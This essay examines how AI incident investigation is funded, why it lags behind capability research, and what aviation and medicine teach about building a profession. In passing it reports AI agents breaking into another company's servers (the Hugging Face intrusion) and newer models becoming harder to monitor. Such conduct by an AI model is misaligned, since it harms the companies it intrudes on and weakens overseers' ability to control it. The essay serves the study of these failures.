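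MIT FutureTech's *Senior Researcher* advertises a post at the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The successful applicant would help to write grant proposals, track budgets and manage junior researchers. On a grant-funded project, senior people spend part of their time raising the money for their own work.

### Programmes, workshops and grants

Mentored programmes offer a less demanding way into the field than a doctorate or a decade in industry. SPAR, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, supported *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Its first two authors, Harleen Kaur Sidhu and Rebecca Scholefield, had no institutional affiliation, and others came from universities in Texas, New York and Paris. Sidhu and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop on technical AI governance at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.

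Elbashir, Kalupahana and Lübbers (2025) used the AI Incident Database in a project on forecasting AI incidents, which they began at a hackathon. Apart Research, the non-profit that ran the hackathon, then helped to fund the project. Business students at George Washington University have also analysed the database as coursework and published their results on its blog, most recently in April 2025.

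These programmes mainly teach people to work with public records. A student can learn to classify news stories without seeing an agent's transcript, but the field is short of people who can investigate inside a company. Frazier's law courses at Texas teach some of the skills auditors need. Accident investigators usually learn much of their craft by working on cases with experienced colleagues, and AI has had few cases where a newcomer could do that.

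Calls for research specifically on AI incidents are rare. In 2023 and 2024 the AI Incident Database invited researchers to submit papers on incidents to a conference on applied AI, under the heading "What happened and why?". The database's blog shows no similar call in 2025 or 2026. McGregor presented at NIST's 2026 workshop, which gave the subject some official attention. Thompson's slides on NIST's website, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, cover how companies are responding to the main AI risks.

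Larger grant programmes have tended to pay for tests that look for dangers in advance. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, chose one group of projects from more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists studies of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks and cause other large-scale harm. Such tests can produce incidents, as OpenAI's did, but the grants aren't intended to fund investigations of them.

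### Who could pay for more investigations

Donors can act quickly, and METR's rules show that a charity can refuse the most obviously compromising money. But donors also decide which failures deserve attention. Open Philanthropy made its grant to the AI Incident Database under a programme on the potential risks of advanced AI. A donor who worries mainly about losing control of powerful models has good reason to fund an inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion, but much less reason to fund one into why an airline's chatbot misquoted a fare. McGregor also doubts that philanthropy suits routine maintenance, which a database needs every year.

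He would rather get steady funding from companies that help others manage risk and comply with regulations. The database announced a one-year trial of such sponsorship in January 2026, led by the firm Trustible. Sponsors get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". These companies sell protection against AI incidents, so they benefit when incidents look numerous and alarming. The database could limit this conflict of interest by keeping sponsors out of decisions about what counts as an incident and by publishing their requests.

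Governments can fund years of work and, unlike donors, can give investigators legal powers. They also have a practical reason to collect reports of failures because they use a lot of AI themselves, according to AI Incident Database slides for NIST, so a government may end up investigating its own system or supplier. Its priorities can also change after an election, and the Cyber Safety Review Board was disbanded after one. Irwin reports that most supporters of independent verification in the United States expect bureaucracy and politics to keep a federal agency from evaluating AI fast enough, while states have smaller budgets.

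Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that private organisations should do the checking under a government licence, because governments can't keep up with the technology and nobody should trust companies to assess themselves. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot scheme that can approve up to five such organisations. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but wouldn't fully protect it from liability.

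A weakness of most of these proposals is that the developer chooses and pays the organisation that certifies it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this arrangement. An organisation that finds too many faults may lose the contract to a more lenient competitor. The problem would be worse in an incident investigation, because a harsh finding could make the client lose a lawsuit as well as its certificate.

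An industry levy would require every developer to pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the investigators. Companies would still lobby over the size of the fee, but none could punish an investigator by withholding its share. The United States already does something similar in finance, where listed companies and brokers pay for the board that oversees their auditors. Voluntary funds offer less protection. The Partnership on AI's *Our Funding* page argues that the organisation, which hosted the AI Incident Database in its early years, stays independent because its corporate partners can't attach conditions to their gifts; however, those partners can still decide not to give again.

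AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for the harm has reason to inspect a developer beforehand and to find out what went wrong afterwards. A good precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of product testing that American insurers paid for in the 1890s because they were worried about electrical fires. The UL Research Institutes descend from it.

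An insurer mainly wants to know about the losses it covers. A near miss costs it nothing, although it might investigate one to set its prices. After a serious incident, it would save money if the cause fell outside the policy, and it may prefer to keep its findings from competitors. Its incentive to investigate also stops at the policy's limit. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and an AI system does $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 2% of the loss. Insurance would therefore work best for frequent, moderate harms, such as agents deleting customers' data. Insurers would have enough of these claims to compare, and could require every policyholder to keep logs.

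## Why failure research has trailed capability research

Research into why AI systems fail in use is small compared with the effort to make them more capable, whoever funds the research. The gap is hard to measure because there seems to be no published count of the papers, money or staff devoted to incident analysis alone. Any estimate has to start from figures for AI safety research as a whole.

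### How large the lag is

The best recent figures come from Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. The share about AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Because the conferences also nearly tripled in size, the number of safety papers grew from about 35 a year to about 1,300.

The other 93.6% includes papers on ethics and on the reliability of ordinary models, because Silva put each paper in only one class and gave those topics separate classes. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted safety and reliability together and looked only at generative AI. In their sample of 9,439 papers from five large companies and six American universities, 1,178 (12%) were about safety or reliability.

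Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on high-stakes uses, such as medicine and finance, and on known problems, such as misinformation and invented facts. These made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Even these figures overstate the amount of incident analysis, since a paper that measures how often chatbots invent medical facts would count without investigating any individual case.

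Literature reviews give a rough idea of how many works investigate AI failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite two works on tracing the causes of single incidents, one of them a blog post, and four analyses of large collections of incidents. Their short workshop paper must have missed some, but even if it missed nine out of ten, the total would be only about 60 over several years, compared with some 1,300 safety papers in 2025 alone.

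Incident analysis has lagged behind capability research, even though safety research as a whole has grown quickly. Most of that growth was in studies of models under test. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics and only 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

### Missing logs and fear of lawsuits

Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence about AI failures because only the companies hold it. Strauss and colleagues say this includes records of users' conversations, internal reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust models, and the results of internal tests. When companies do share data with academics, they typically restrict it tightly and require approval before publication.

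Lack of access to logs explains why outsiders publish so little about failures in use, but the companies have the logs and also publish little. In the sample from Strauss and colleagues, they publish slightly less on the subject than universities do. That comparison somewhat understates the companies' output because it leaves out system cards, which gave METR 21 of its 44 agent incidents. Companies may also study many failures without writing papers about them.

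Even the companies don't see every failure of their models. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy, covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not its business customers. Clio would not have covered a failure like Air Canada's in a product that another firm had built on Anthropic's model.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons to play down problems, in addition to the fear of liability that McGregor describes. The legal risk is real, since nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers were under way in May 2025. But the evidence that such fears suppress research is circumstantial. A company that finds a fault in its product may simply fix it and move on, without considering either legal risk or publication.

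Software companies have published notices of their own security flaws for decades, even though these are embarrassing and can lead to lawsuits. They follow settled customs about whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. Embarrassment alone therefore can't be what stops them from publishing other failures. No such customs exist for a chatbot's bad advice or an agent's deleted files, and that probably matters as much as embarrassment.

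### What earns academic credit

A young researcher needs papers at well-known conferences, and reviewers there usually expect a new method that beats earlier ones on a standard test. An account of an incident covers a single case and has no earlier result to improve on. The researcher may also spend months negotiating access, with no guarantee of a publishable result.

Silva's figures fit this explanation, but they cover only accepted conference papers. If 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, that may be because reviewers reject case studies or because researchers don't write them. Comparing acceptance rates for case studies and metric-based papers would help show which, though researchers who expect rejection may never submit.

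Some incident research gets published, mostly at small venues. The causal framework for agents by Ezell and colleagues and the catalogue of model risks by Rao and colleagues appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society that accepted 238 papers in 2025. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference in Silva's sample, accepted 5,286.

There seems to be no survey asking practitioners what puts them off failure research. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software. *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill* reports a three-month study of twelve engineers, done for a master's thesis and based on research from 2017. Its author undertook the study partly because the literature described post-mortem practices so poorly, even though the industry held post-mortems constantly.

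### Replaced models and release dates

The outside report on the Hugging Face intrusion appeared on 26 August 2026. By 1 September the press was already reporting concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra, its newer model. An academic who spent a year studying the July agents would have published findings about a model few people still used.

The replacement of old models by new ones probably discourages some researchers from studying failures, but it's one of the weaker explanations. A developer can keep an old model for investigators, and successive models share training methods, so a cause found in one may well exist in the next. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, worked on the Hugging Face inquiry and also on why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor.

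Pressure to release models quickly is harder to dismiss. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty Democratic members of Congress to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that, months before the intrusion, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar.

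That account is third-hand, and it concerns monitoring, not research. But investigators depend on the records that monitoring produces, so a company that saves time on monitoring also limits research into failures. Strauss and colleagues cite evidence of a slower change in the same direction, as companies bring research teams closer to product teams and keep more findings to themselves. Companies don't always put release dates first. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in the autumn of 2026, though only after the intrusion.

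### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside investigators depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine, as METR has acknowledged about itself, and so do the employees who help them. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

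OpenAI said the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

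The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the inquiry had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". Balesni was negotiating with people outside the company over commitments to keep models monitorable. They say senior staff knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

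In Wang's case, she says, OpenAI's stated reason was that she had read an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access to that inbox for recruiting and did not revoke that access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, an allegation the company has not set out publicly. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators, who was then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

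Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the messages that might have cleared or incriminated the researchers no longer exist. The two versions of Korbak's case may describe the same conduct. OpenAI could have seen a candid message to an investigator as mishandled information, while Korbak could have seen it as ordinary work. Written rules agreed before the inquiry began would have made that dispute much less likely.

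The dismissals can't explain a lag that existed long before October 2026, but they could prolong it. Korbak and colleagues say people they worked with at OpenAI are now afraid to speak. That claim serves their interests, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested it. Yet the worry is reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because an employee who doesn't know which message led to Korbak's dismissal will find it safest to send investigators as few as possible. Casar and the other members of Congress asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them.

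### The case that others already do this work

Some people would say that failure research seems to lag mostly because the work goes by other names. Security teams investigate intrusions, reliability engineers investigate outages, and red teams try to make a system misbehave before its release. None of them would call this AI incident analysis, and most of it never becomes a research paper. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring at AI providers: filters that screen conversations live, slower programs that re-examine what the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Nearly all of this work is missing from publication counts.

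That is a good objection to the figures. Anthropic's explanation of its three infrastructure bugs was excellent incident analysis, and Hugging Face's security staff reconstructed most of the July attack within days. But these professions tend to investigate only their own subject, as OpenAI's responders did when they repaired one service and did not address the agents' behaviour. Red teams are limited in another way, because they look for failures that someone has already thought of.

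Software post-mortems leave out much of what an accident board would examine. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* reports on a survey of companies' post-mortem templates. The most common elements were a summary, a timeline and a list of actions, while broad findings about the organisation were among the rarest.

A second objection, that there was little to investigate until recently, holds only for newer kinds of failure. Agents that can break into another company's servers are new, which explains why the first inside investigations date from 2026. But wrong answers, faulty transcriptions and biased decisions have been plentiful for years, and few of the hundreds of incidents that the AI Incident Database records each year have a published cause.

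### How aviation and medicine built a profession

Neither aviation nor medicine began to investigate its failures systematically until outsiders forced the issue.

| | Aviation in the United States | Patient safety in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Early work | 1926: the Commerce Department must investigate crashes | 1978: a study of mishaps in anaesthesia |
| Public trigger | Crashes in 1931 and 1935 that killed famous passengers | A fatal overdose in 1994, and an estimate of total deaths in 1999 |
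| What Congress did | 1938: created a separate Air Safety Board | 2001: provided $50 million for research |
| Signs of a profession | University training from 1952, a society of investigators from 1964 | A foundation for anaesthesia safety from 1985, a general certificate from 2012 |

The Commerce Department at first kept most of its crash findings confidential. In 1931 a wooden wing failed on an airliner over Kansas, killing eight people, including Knute Rockne, the country's best-known football coach. The public demanded an explanation, and the department had to release its findings. Four years later a crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department investigated the crash even though the flight had relied on the department's own radio and weather services, and a Senate committee put much of the blame on the department. An independent board followed but lasted only two years,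 and the NTSB was not created until 1967.

Medical errors drew less press attention than crashes because patients died one at a time, often of something that looked like their illness. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer in Boston, interviewed 47 anaesthetists in the 1970s and collected 359 preventable incidents, most of which involved human error. Researchers at Harvard then reviewed about 30,000 hospital records from New York and found that treatment had injured 3.7% of patients. The death of Betsy Lehman, a newspaper health columnist given a fourfold overdose of chemotherapy, gave the public an identifiable victim. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine used the New York study and a later one to estimate that errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans in hospital each year.

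Patient safety research grew after its funding did. Henry Stelfox and colleagues calculated that patient safety's share of federally funded medical research awards rose from 5 per 100,000 before the 1999 report to 141 after it, while its share of medical publications rose from 59 to 164 per 100,000. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2%, so a field can become a profession while producing a tiny fraction of the literature. The share of papers is therefore a poor guide to whether AI incident analysis has become a profession. Permanent jobs, training and a right to see the evidence are better signs.

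AI has not been especially slow compared with aviation or medicine. Aviation took 38 years to get from a legal duty to investigate accidents to a society of investigators, while the AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and opened to the public only in 2020. Most AI failures resemble medical errors more than plane crashes, because they affect people one at a time and many victims never know. The Harvard study may therefore be the most useful model to copy. Independent reviewers could take a random sample of conversations and agent runs from several companies and count the harmful failures to estimate how often they occur, which incident databases can't show.

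### What would help

Such a study would need protected access to company data. Strauss and colleagues propose structured access to logs, traces and the data used to train models, with legal protection for companies that provide it. Commercial tools already record much of this in standard formats, so the technical obstacle is shrinking. Privacy is a harder problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people recovered identities from supposedly anonymized data. Reviewers could work on a company's premises to reduce this risk, but they would also need the right to publish without the company's approval. Access of this kind would address the best-documented cause of the lag, but companies have little reason to grant it unless a law requires them to.

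A journal or conference track for case studies would be much cheaper. Medicine again has a model in WebM&M, an online publication that a federal health agency has run since 2003. Clinicians can submit errors anonymously, and experts analyse them. Editors of an AI version could judge papers by whether they preserved the evidence and tested rival explanations, rather than whether they introduced a new method. That would give academics credit for careful work on a single failure. It would not give them access to logs, so early issues would probably depend on open-weight models, public court records and companies willing to describe their own mistakes.

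Fellowships could train investigators, as long as the fellows work on real cases and don't just sort news reports. A program could place them for a year with a government tester, an accident board or a company's incident team, and pay them from an independent fund. Fellows at a company would face the same uncertainty as Korbak about what they may tell outsiders, so the company would have to specify this in their contract.

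Whistleblower laws are narrower than the OpenAI dispute might suggest. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. It doesn't cover routine conversations with a non-profit such as METR. Korbak says he was doing a job that OpenAI had given him, not reporting a hidden danger. He lacked a written statement of what he could share with METR, and an assurance that OpenAI would not punish him for staying within it. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out such rules for its remaining employees. Any company that invites investigators in could do the same before they arrive.
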